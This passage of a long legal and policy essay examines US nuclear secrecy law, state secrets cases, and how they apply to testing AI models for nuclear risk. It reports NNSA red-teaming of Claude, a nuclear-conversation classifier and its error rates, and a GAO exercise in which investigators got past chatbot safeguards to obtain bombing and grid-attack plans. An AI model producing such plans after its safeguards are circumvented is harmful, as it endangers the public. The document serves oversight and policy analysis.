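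The courts have therefore not settled whether the Constitution allows born secrecy for private work. By dropping the case, the government avoided an appeal ruling that might have gone against it, and remained free to use its reading of the Act in future. Even a defence victory might not have resolved whether the Act was constitutional, because Morland's lawyers argued mainly that the information was already public, which he later regretted.

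A court once stopped publication for six months under this Act, but the government did not prosecute the people who defied it by publishing similar material. Neither fact reliably predicts what would happen to someone in Morland's position today.

### John Aristotle Phillips

Another well-known story about the born-secret doctrine is that of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics undergraduate who in 1976 designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that an average student could do it, and that the government therefore needed to guard plutonium better. His purpose was close to that of a safety disclosure, because he demonstrated a danger to get officials to reduce it.

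Writers often say that the government classified Phillips's paper. Zhang and Henderson repeat this and add that the government made the paper illegal to distribute, but they name no official, order or date. Quist's account of disputes over privately produced Restricted Data covers *Scientific American*, the centrifuge companies, a nuclear fusion company and *The Progressive*, but not Phillips. That is only weak evidence against the claim, because Quist may have left him out. The claim is unproven without a document or a first-hand account from an official.

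The claim that officials classified Phillips's paper also fits poorly with the doctrine it is supposed to illustrate. If the paper contained Restricted Data, it was already restricted when he wrote it, on the born-secret reading, and officials had no need to classify it. They could only have recognised its status or declassified it. The story also does not show that the bomb would have worked, since nobody built it.

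### Private inventions since 1979

The Energy Department still claims authority over private work but has made that authority harder for its officials to use. Under regulations that took effect in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. According to the eCFR, the rule is still in force and neither official may delegate the decision. The rule protects only people in the United States who are not working under a government contract.

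The Secretary first used this procedure on June 26, 2001, for information about SILEX, a way of using lasers to separate isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. Countries enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs by separating its isotopes. The technology had commercial value, so the decision affected a business rather than a political magazine like The Progressive.

The requirement for a written decision is difficult to reconcile with born secrecy, because the Secretary's signature should add nothing if information is restricted from birth. Quist objects on similar grounds to another part of the 1998 regulations, which told officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need to do so. In his view, the Act itself classifies the information, and officials can only recognise this or declassify it. A defendant could argue that private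 work is not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs. Prosecutors could answer that the regulation only governs how the department makes its own decisions, and cannot narrow a criminal statute.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which revised the regulations, reports that very few private organisations have access to Restricted Data, mainly companies with special access permits and those working on isotope separation. That count covers organisations the department already knows about, so it would leave out a writer like Morland, or an AI company whose model produced a weapon design that nobody had asked the department to review.

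According to the same regulations, people with access to Restricted Data can damage national security by commenting on material in the open literature, because a comment may confirm which published claims are true. A scientist with a clearance may therefore be unable to tell a reporter whether a nuclear claim is accurate, even if it is on a public website.

After the Secretary decides that private information is Restricted Data, the department must publish a notice in the Federal Register, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. The notice must protect both national security and the private party's interests, and need not reveal any details of the decision. Another researcher who had worked out the same information could read the notice without realising that it applied to them.

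## Nuclear-risk tests of AI models at national laboratories

Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act with weapons laboratories and reactors in mind, but its definition of Restricted Data may also cover text an AI model generates. This makes it hard for a company to find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most of the company's staff would not recognise a correct design, and if the model produced one, they might break the law by passing it on. Since 2024 Anthropic has therefore left the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile.

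### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The company did not disclose what they found, but told Axios it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

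The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's report on a new model) dates the formal partnership to February 2024. In it, Anthropic says it does "not run internal evaluations for Nuclear and Radiological Risk" and does "not publish the results" of the NNSA's tests. Anthropic does not see most of those results either, because the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic" to protect nuclear information.

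The managers who decide whether to release a model therefore know less about its nuclear abilities than the officials who tested it. The public knows almost nothing, because the card does not state whether the model passed. For biology, by contrast, the same card reports that the model scored 0.483 on a set of virology questions, compared with 0.221 for human experts, and explains how the company interpreted the result.

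The Opus 4.6 card groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, and its table of contents has no nuclear heading. The NNSA may still be testing the models, but the headings don't show whether it is.

### The nuclear classifier

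In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as a way to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from talk about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team.

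Anthropic built the classifier from that list. It did not test the classifier on real conversations because it had to protect its users' privacy, and the NNSA could not share classified material. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this process to improve the classifier.

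The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and did not flag any harmless ones. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about eleven, and 80 harmless ones. Eighty is a small number to support a claim about false alarms. Even if the 80 were a random sample of harmless conversations, a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of such conversations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80.

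Real traffic also contains a far smaller share of harmful conversations than the test did. Suppose 10 in 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless.

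The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running. This is useful evidence that it works outside the original test, but it does not show how many real attempts the classifier misses. The original test measured the classifier's agreement with the NNSA's labels on prompts modelled on the NNSA's examples, not whether Claude's answers would help anyone build a weapon.

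### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier protects nothing if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

A model trained on public text might combine public facts into something secret, as the government argued Howard Morland had done in the *Progressive* case. The classifier could be useful even if Claude's answers are worthless, because it may identify a user who is trying to build a weapon.

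Khlaaf's criticism is stronger if it is about evidence. Anthropic's announcement does not reveal what the NNSA's red team got out of Claude, so readers can't judge how much danger the classifier removes. Her criticism and Anthropic's assurance both depend on test results that the public can't see.

### The legal status of each piece

Prompts written by cleared staff may be Restricted Data even if the model refuses to answer them, because a weapons designer's question can reveal which materials or measurements matter. The status of the NNSA's list of indicators is less clear. Anthropic's description shows that its team could receive the list, but not that the list is unclassified or that the team may share it.

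A model's answers are Restricted Data if they contain weapon design information that the government has not declassified. An expert's grading of those answers could be more sensitive than the answers, because a model can produce ten contradictory designs and an untrained reader wouldn't know which to believe until a cleared physicist marked one as correct.

A single overall score reveals nothing about how a bomb works. Scores broken down by topic could reveal more, particularly alongside the answers. Even a harmless score may be classified under ordinary secrecy rules, because the government produced it.

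The classifier probably has the same status as the list Anthropic built it from. Anthropic runs the classifier on a commercial service and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which suggests that the NNSA does not regard the general method as secret. The detailed instructions or training examples could still be restricted. Claude's weights existed before the NNSA began its tests, and the tests don't change them. If the weights are Restricted Data, it is because of what the model learned in training.

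### Could a model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the instructions together from public sources. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear information from an open model's weights, the weights might be "born secret" from the moment training put the information there. If the company keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret.

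The argument about answers fits the Act's broad definition, but the argument about weights is harder to apply in practice. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the restriction might cover only the weights responsible for the nuclear information. However, a model's knowledge is usually spread over many weights that it also uses for other tasks, so officials would probably have to restrict the whole file. Every engineer who handled it might then need a clearance.

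The main offence requires both Restricted Data and a particular state of mind. Companies that sell chatbots do not intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so the government would have to show that they had "reason to believe such data will be utilized" in that way. Zhang and Henderson think developers' warnings could help the government prove this. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

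That seems too quick. The statute refers to "such data", meaning the particular information communicated, and it requires reason to believe that someone will use that information, not merely that someone could. A general forecast about future models doesn't meet either requirement well. A company also doesn't read most of its model's answers before customers do.

The government would have a much better case if the NNSA had told a company that its model gives accurate weapon designs and the company then published the weights. Foreign governments could download them, and the company could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen that. Testing can therefore put a careful developer in a worse legal position than one that did no testing. The NNSA's practice of sharing only high-level results may reduce that risk a little, though a plain warning would probably be enough to give a company "reason to believe".

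Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to tell developers how to test for them. They say private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for smaller ones. They also think federal law may already override some state rules on nuclear risks from AI, because the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law on the subject. If courts agreed, a state might be unable to require companies to report such risks. Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether restricting information makes sense once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

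### What an employee could say about a bad result

Suppose the NNSA warns Anthropic that a new model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons, managers release it anyway, and an employee wants to tell a reporter. Saying only that managers ignored a warning reveals nothing about weapon design, so the statement seems very unlikely to be Restricted Data. It could still reveal classified information if an official had classified the test result. In that case, an employee with a clearance would break their agreement with the government by telling the reporter, and might face prosecution. An employee who heard about the warning in an unclassified meeting would face less risk under secrecy law, but might still breach a contract with the company.

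The employee can speak more freely about the company's own conduct. They could tell the reporter when managers received the results, whether the managers waited for them before the release, and whether the classifier was switched on. This information would be enough to accuse the company of negligence, though a sceptical reporter would want proof.

The employee could not safely hand over the proof. Prompts and answers from the tests may be Restricted Data, so giving them even to an American reporter could be a crime. Listing the subjects on which the model did well carries a similar risk, because readers would learn which of the model's answers to trust. The employee also cannot assume that a California regulator may receive the material, because access to Restricted Data requires federal authorisation.

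The employee might instead try to reproduce the failure at home with an ordinary account. The NNSA would not own the resulting transcript, and the employee could cite the Energy Department's special procedure for privately generated information, although the procedure might not protect them from prosecution. They could also end up with a weapon design on a personal laptop and no easy way to check whether it was accurate.

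### How outsiders could check

In April 2026, investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators used well-known techniques to get past the safeguards and obtained workable attack plans within 12 hours. Two of the chatbots helped plan bombings, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. The investigators checked the plans by conducting surveillance and research and consulting a fire department's bomb squad commander. GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November with the details redacted.

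Investigators with the right clearances could do something similar for nuclear weapons, but a correct answer from the public version of Claude would put Restricted Data on a commercial server, a problem GAO did not have. Testing a copy in a secure facility would show what the model can answer, but not necessarily whether the safeguards on the public service work. A good check would need both kinds of test, perhaps with harmless substitute questions for the public version.

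GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and it tested each chatbot only once, so customers can't use its report to choose the safer product. A nuclear report could be more informative without describing a weapon. The NNSA could name the model it tested, state whether the safeguards were on, and announce whether the model stayed below a limit the agency had set beforehand. Readers would still have to trust the NNSA, but it has less interest in a favourable result than the company selling the model.

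Researchers can also compare what companies publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a comparison can show that a company has stopped reporting on a subject, but not how the model performed.

Testers outside the United States may have to wait to test new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them.

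### The ATOMIC Act

A bill in the U.S. House would turn the voluntary tests into a national programme. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (ATOMIC Act, H.R. 9965) would direct the NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it on July 27, 2026.

Under the ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information. Developers could also qualify through heavy use of computing power, according to Deseret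 News (2026). It gives the bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10²⁶ operations "per second", but presumably means the total used in training, since no computer comes close to that speed.

The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include "the generation of restricted data". That wording supports Zhang and Henderson's view that a model's answers can be Restricted Data, although one bill does not settle what the 1954 Act means. The definition also does not depend on anyone's guilt, so a model could cause an "incident" even if nobody at the company had reason to expect it.

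The Energy Department would give Congress a first report on trends, capabilities and risks within a year, then update it annually during the seven-year programme. The sponsors emphasise protecting companies' trade secrets. Jacobs's summary mentions neither a public version of the reports nor protection for employees who disclose a bad result. Congress would learn more than it does now, but those employees' legal position might not change.

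The programme could also miss some of the models that worry Zhang and Henderson most, because a smaller company could publish the weights of a capable model without meeting the $2 billion threshold. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would effectively cover smaller ones, because many smaller models are trained on the larger ones' answers. That argument is only partly convincing, since a model trained this way may have much of the larger model's knowledge without any of its safeguards.

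### Classified tests of hacking ability

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created separate secret tests of AI models' ability to hack. The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses a model's cyber capabilities and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government gets access for 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains.

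The results of these tests fall under ordinary classification rather than the Restricted Data rules, and that classification does not prevent a company from publishing tests it ran itself. Anthropic's September card reports the company's own results on several hacking benchmarks. An employee who thinks those results are misleading could dispute them without drawing on the NSA's assessment, as long as the evidence contains no export-controlled technical details. An employee worried about nuclear risk has no comparable company results to dispute.

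The rules around the cyber tests are secret too. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration also declined to publish the wider framework for frontier models, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

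The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But in late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad launch. An employee who believes a company released a model against the government's advice may therefore be unable to check what standard the model had to meet. Officials could use a classified briefing, which the employee is not cleared to attend, to tell managers that the model failed.

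## Government secrecy that hid negligence, from Reynolds to Rocky Flats

If officials classify the result of an AI model test, outsiders have to trust that they did so for security and not to avoid blame. The best-known American case on this problem, United States v. Reynolds, arose from a 1948 plane crash. It led the Supreme Court to recognise the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The privilege is a rule of evidence and not a criminal offence, so it cannot send a whistleblower to prison, but it can stop a whistleblower's lawsuit from reaching trial.

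### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers, according to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The civilians killed were engineers at the Radio Corporation of America, an Air Force contractor.

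Their widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force first cited its own regulation against releasing such reports. When the judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege because the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

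The judge ordered the government to show him the papers privately so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When it refused, he treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the award in 1951. According to *Statement by Louis Fisher* (Fisher, 2008), Senate testimony by a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, the court thought judges could be trusted with secrets. It also warned that if officials could keep such papers from judges, they might next withhold records simply to avoid embarrassment.

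### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in March 1953, without reading the report. The government had argued mainly that department heads could withhold any document if they thought doing so was in the public interest. The Court did not rule on that argument and relied on a narrower privilege for military secrets.

Under the Court's test, only the government can claim or waive the privilege, and the head of the department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The judge examines the claim more closely the more the other side needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can override the privilege, and the judge should not insist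 on seeing the evidence, even alone.

The justices found it likely enough that a report on this flight would mention the secret equipment. They also thought the widows' need for the report was weak, because the widows had not accepted the offer to question the crew.

Any accident on a secret mission looks dangerous to discuss, whatever the accident report contains. Fisher objects that a judge who cannot see the documents must rely mostly on what officials say about them. The government's offer of witnesses was a better reason for the ruling, but survivors may know what happened in the cockpit without knowing whether maintenance staff had carried out an order months earlier.

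The widows' lawyers apparently did question the survivors after the ruling. The case then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### What the accident report contained

Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the crash. In 2000 she came across a website of old Air Force accident reports and found the one the government had withheld, which was no longer classified. She hoped to learn about her father's secret project, but she told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Judith Loether* (Loether, 2008) that the report contained nothing about it.

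She found a series of mistakes instead. Engine 1 was on fire, but the pilot shut down engine 4. The co-pilot mistakenly thought he had turned it back on. The flight engineer cut the fuel to engine 2 instead of the burning engine, which left the plane with one working engine out of four. The Air Force had also never installed a heat shield meant to prevent such fires. Nobody had stamped the report "secret".

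A trade newsletter, *Inside the Air Force*, reviewed the declassified papers and also found nothing obviously sensitive. Stephens (2003) reports in *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* that the investigators blamed the Air Force for not following its own orders to modify the plane's exhaust assembly, the apparent source of the fire, and for not properly briefing the civilians on emergency procedures. The widows had needed this evidence.

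The Department of Justice reads the same papers differently. Its 2006 brief, *Herring v. United States*, concedes that they do not describe the secret equipment in detail. But they named the squadron running the project and revealed that the project needed aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. The department argued that releasing the papers could have led to further disclosures about Project Banshee, an effort to build a pilotless guided missile. The link to Banshee is plausible, since the word appears in Palya's notebooks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*.

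Fisher replies that dropping bombs is what bombers do, and that newspapers had reported the altitude and the secret equipment the day after the crash. The department answers that a news story is not official confirmation. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the Air Force could not have blacked out a few lines and given the judge the rest.

The government has a better argument about the engines. A district judge found that the papers described the B-29's mechanical problems and the Air Force's remedies in detail that an enemy could have used. If so, the faulty exhaust was both a military secret and the proof of negligence. Secrecy about a weakness then protects whoever failed to repair it, even if nobody intends a cover-up. A report on a broken safeguard in an AI model could raise the same problem, because the details that show what the company neglected could also help attackers.

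### Why the families lost again

In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to correct its earlier judgment, but it refused. They then sued in a federal court in Pennsylvania for the difference between the award and the settlement. With interest, that difference had grown to more than $1 million. The judge dismissed the suit, and the Third Circuit, which had sided with the widows in 1951, upheld the dismissal.

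The families had to prove "fraud upon the court". Judge Aldisert's appeal ruling in *Herring v. United States* (2005) defined this as an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that succeeds in deceiving it. Because the families accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show perjury. A statement is not perjury if it has a reasonable, truthful reading.

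The appeal depended on what the word "its" referred to. Finletter had written that the airplane carried confidential equipment and that "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families thought "its" meant the equipment, which the report did not discuss, while the court thought it meant the airplane, whose workings the report did discuss. The court's reading is more natural, since equipment doesn't have a mission, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their original Supreme Court brief.

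Aldisert therefore never had to decide whether the report contained a real secret. He mentioned the squadron, the bombs and the altitude only in a footnote, adding that judges can hardly know what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. The ruling means the families could not prove perjury, and it does not vindicate the decision to withhold the report. The 1953 majority had worried about the electronic equipment, not the engines, and its guess about what the report said on that equipment was largely wrong.

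The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in May 2006. The Justice Department had warned that a ruling for them would let people reopen old cases whenever the government declassified something. Fisher thinks the courts cared too much about finality and too little about whether officials had misled them.

### A whistleblower without a trial

Sibel Edmonds became a contract translator for the FBI nine days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. She told her superiors that a colleague had improper contacts with targets of FBI investigations and that the translation office was badly run. The FBI ended her contract in March 2002. She sued that July, claiming, among other things, that the FBI had retaliated against her for speaking up.

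Attorney General John Ashcroft claimed the state secrets privilege. According to Judge Reggie Walton's opinion, reprinted in the ACLU's *Edmonds Cert. Petition Appendix*, the privilege can end a lawsuit if the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret evidence, if the defendant needs that evidence for a valid defence, or if the whole subject of the lawsuit is a secret.

Walton examined the claim more closely than the Supreme Court had in *Reynolds*. He read several classified declarations from officials and ordered the government to explain why it could not separate the sensitive information from the rest. But earlier rulings required him to give officials "utmost deference". He concluded that Edmonds's duties and the events around her firing were both secret. Without that information, she could not prove why the FBI had fired her, and the FBI could not defend itself. In July 2004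 he dismissed the case "with great consternation". He had considered pausing it until the information was no longer secret, but thought the threat of terrorism would last indefinitely.

The D.C. Circuit refused requests from newspapers and broadcasters to open its hearing. Its judgment in *Edmonds v. Department of Justice* (2005) adopts Walton's reasons in a single sentence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Edmonds v. Department of Justice*, 2005).

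The same month Walton dismissed the suit, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General finished a 100-page report on her allegations, and the FBI classified it. The office released a public summary, *A Review of the FBI's Actions in Connection With Allegations Raised By* (2005), in January 2005. The investigators found that many of her claims about the colleague had some basis in fact and that the FBI had not investigated them properly. They did not conclude that anyone had spied, and they found most of her other complaints unsupported. But they judged that her allegations were the most significant factor in her dismissal. The FBI disagreed, blaming security violations and disruption. The rules protecting FBI whistleblowers did not cover her because she was a contractor.

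So six months after a court found the question of retaliation too secret to try, the government published an answer to it. This suggests that the main conclusion was less sensitive than the evidence for it. It doesn't prove that Walton was wrong, because investigators can read classified files and leave them out of a summary, whereas each side in a trial can challenge the other's evidence.

The Justice Department also retroactively classified briefings that the FBI had given Congress about Edmonds two years earlier, according to the ACLU's *Government is Abusing "States Secrets Privilege" to Cover Up National Security Blunders*. The ACLU, which represented Edmonds, called this an attempt to strengthen the case for dismissal. The Inspector General mentions complaints from Congress about the classification but does not judge the motive.

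The privilege can also end a lawsuit against a private company. Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the defence contractor TRW, claimed that the company had falsified test documents to make it appear that a missile defence technology could tell missiles from decoys. Stephens reports that a court dismissed her case in early 2003, after the government argued that disclosing key evidence would endanger national security. An AI employee fired for objecting to a release might face the same problem if the proof were in a classified government test of the model.

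In a criminal trial, by contrast, the government generally cannot withhold evidence that is material to the defence and still win a conviction. An employee on trial for a disclosure might therefore have a stronger claim to see the secret documents than one who sues over losing their job.

### How often does this happen?

Some former officials think embarrassment is a common motive for secrecy. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, told the justices that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely endanger the country. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" from their publication, and that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. Griswold was well placed to judge the Pentagon Papers case, but his remark about officials in general is only his opinion.

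The known cases can't show how often the government has used the state secrets privilege to hide a mistake. Experts cited by Stephens in 2003 estimated that it had claimed the privilege about two dozen times in fifty years. The public can usually check a claim only after the government releases the documents, and the government has more reason to withhold documents that contain real secrets. The cases outsiders can check may therefore make secrecy look worse than it usually is. But the *Reynolds* report stayed hidden for about fifty years and was found by accident, so other mistakes may still be hidden.

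Fisher supported a Senate bill in 2008 that would have given judges access to the disputed evidence. He also wanted the bill to state that the government may not use the privilege to hide illegal acts. Congress did not pass the bill, and the Supreme Court was still applying the *Reynolds* test in 2022, in *United States v. Zubaydah*.

### Rocky Flats

Several kinds of secrecy overlapped at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver. Workers there made plutonium cores for American bombs from the early 1950s until 1989. Dow Chemical ran the plant for the government until 1975, when Rockwell International took over.

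Plutonium can catch fire in air, and major fires broke out at Rocky Flats in 1957 and 1969. The 1957 fire damaged the filters meant to keep plutonium inside the building. Drums of contaminated oil stood outdoors for years and leaked into the soil. After the 1969 fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, found plutonium in soil outside the plant. The Atomic Energy Commission then acknowledged that the drums had leaked.

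Some workers tried to raise the alarm. James Stone, a Rockwell engineer, predicted in 1982 that a plan to mix toxic pond sludge with cement to form solid blocks would fail. Rockwell laid him off in 1986, and the next year he took his concerns and 2,300 pages of documents to the FBI. Two other employees, Jacqueline Brever and Karen Pitts, spoke to investigators and later sued, alleging that they had been harassed for it.

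On June 6, 1989, about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including illegal storage of hazardous waste, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury, who had heard evidence for more than two years, had wanted to charge people at both Rockwell and the Energy Department. The jurors wrote a report, but the judge refused to release it in full. A Denver newspaper printed leaked parts in 1992, and the judge published an edited version in January 1993.

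Nuclear classification covered the design of the bomb parts, the production figures and the amounts of plutonium at the plant. Some of this was worth protecting because it could help a foreign government estimate the size of the American arsenal. The secrecy also made it harder for neighbours to work out how much plutonium might have escaped. But the contamination outside the fence was not weapon design information, and Martell found it without a clearance. The Energy Department had also long kept outside inspectors away without classifying anything, by arguing that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from hazardous waste law. A court rejected that argument in 1984 in a case about another site.

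Grand jury secrecy hid the testimony and the charges the jurors had wanted to bring. This secrecy applies to grand jury investigations in general, whether or not they involve nuclear weapons. It binds jurors and prosecutors but generally not witnesses, so the workers could still describe in public what they had seen, as long as they left out classified details.

The plea deal meant there was no criminal trial, where both sides would have had to present their evidence in public. Prosecutors defended the decision not to charge individuals, but the jurors disagreed. Outsiders cannot fully judge who was right because much of the record is still secret.

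Stone's lawsuit reached a jury, unlike Edmonds's, even though it concerned a nuclear weapons plant. He accused Rockwell of making false claims to the government about its handling of waste, and in 1999 the jury found against the company over the cement blocks. The judgment came to about $4.2 million. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone could not share in it, though the government kept its award. Stone had correctly predicted that the blocks would fail, but he had blamed the piping. They actually failed because a new foreman, who took over after Stone left, used too little cement.

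## Proposals to restrict AI research by law as nuclear research is

Under current US law, an AI researcher usually needs only their employer's permission to publish a new training method. Some writers on AI risk want governments to ban the publication of a class of AI research, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons information. Training methods are ordinarily EAR99 today, so an employee who wants to report a danger can describe them to most recipients without a licence. Under the proposed law, the same description could be a crime, even if the recipient were an American.

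No bill in Congress appears to restrict AI research the way the law restricts nuclear research. The ATOMIC Act would have national laboratories test AI models, and the Remote Access Security Act would control who may use them, but neither would stop a researcher from publishing a paper. The detailed proposals come from a few people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, co-wrote the two main ones.

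### A statute for the United States

In September 2025 Mark and Scher examined two policies: requiring government approval before a company releases a model, and classifying AI research. They call both sound but don't endorse prioritizing either. They argue for classification on the grounds that research can be dangerous as well as finished models, because a published method could help someone else build what the government had refused to approve. Agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and publishing classified research would have consequences similar to those for leaking other classified information.

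No agency has that power now. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to support an executive order on AI, but conclude it exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to suppress research. Recent Supreme Court decisions also make it risky to rely on a broad reading of an old law. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) relied on the major questions doctrine, which Legion invoked against the Anthropic order. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. Congress would have to pass a new law that plainly covers research.

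The agency would then have to keep up with the field, but a significant new rule can take 240 days, not counting the time to write it: 90 days in White House review, up to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. The agency also needs separate approval to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures.

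The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Labelling a paper "classified" does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it, so the government would have to ask a court for an order. Mark and Scher call such an order a "classic" prior restraint and distinguish it from a licensing system with deadlines and a right of appeal. To meet the Pentagon Papers standard, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In the *Progressive* case, it could point to a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Nobody has seen AI cause comparable destruction, so Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a restraint only if the government presents hard evidence.

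Licensing models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach law and peaceful negotiation to listed terrorist organisations. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent.

The Pentagon Papers standard applies to prior restraints, so it may protect researchers less than it seems to. The government could instead wait for publication and then prosecute. A court would still closely scrutinize a law that punishes speech for its content, but the prospect of prison could keep a researcher from publishing before any judge considered whether the law was constitutional. The government could also make secrecy a condition of a contract or security clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his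 writing for review.

### A treaty with China

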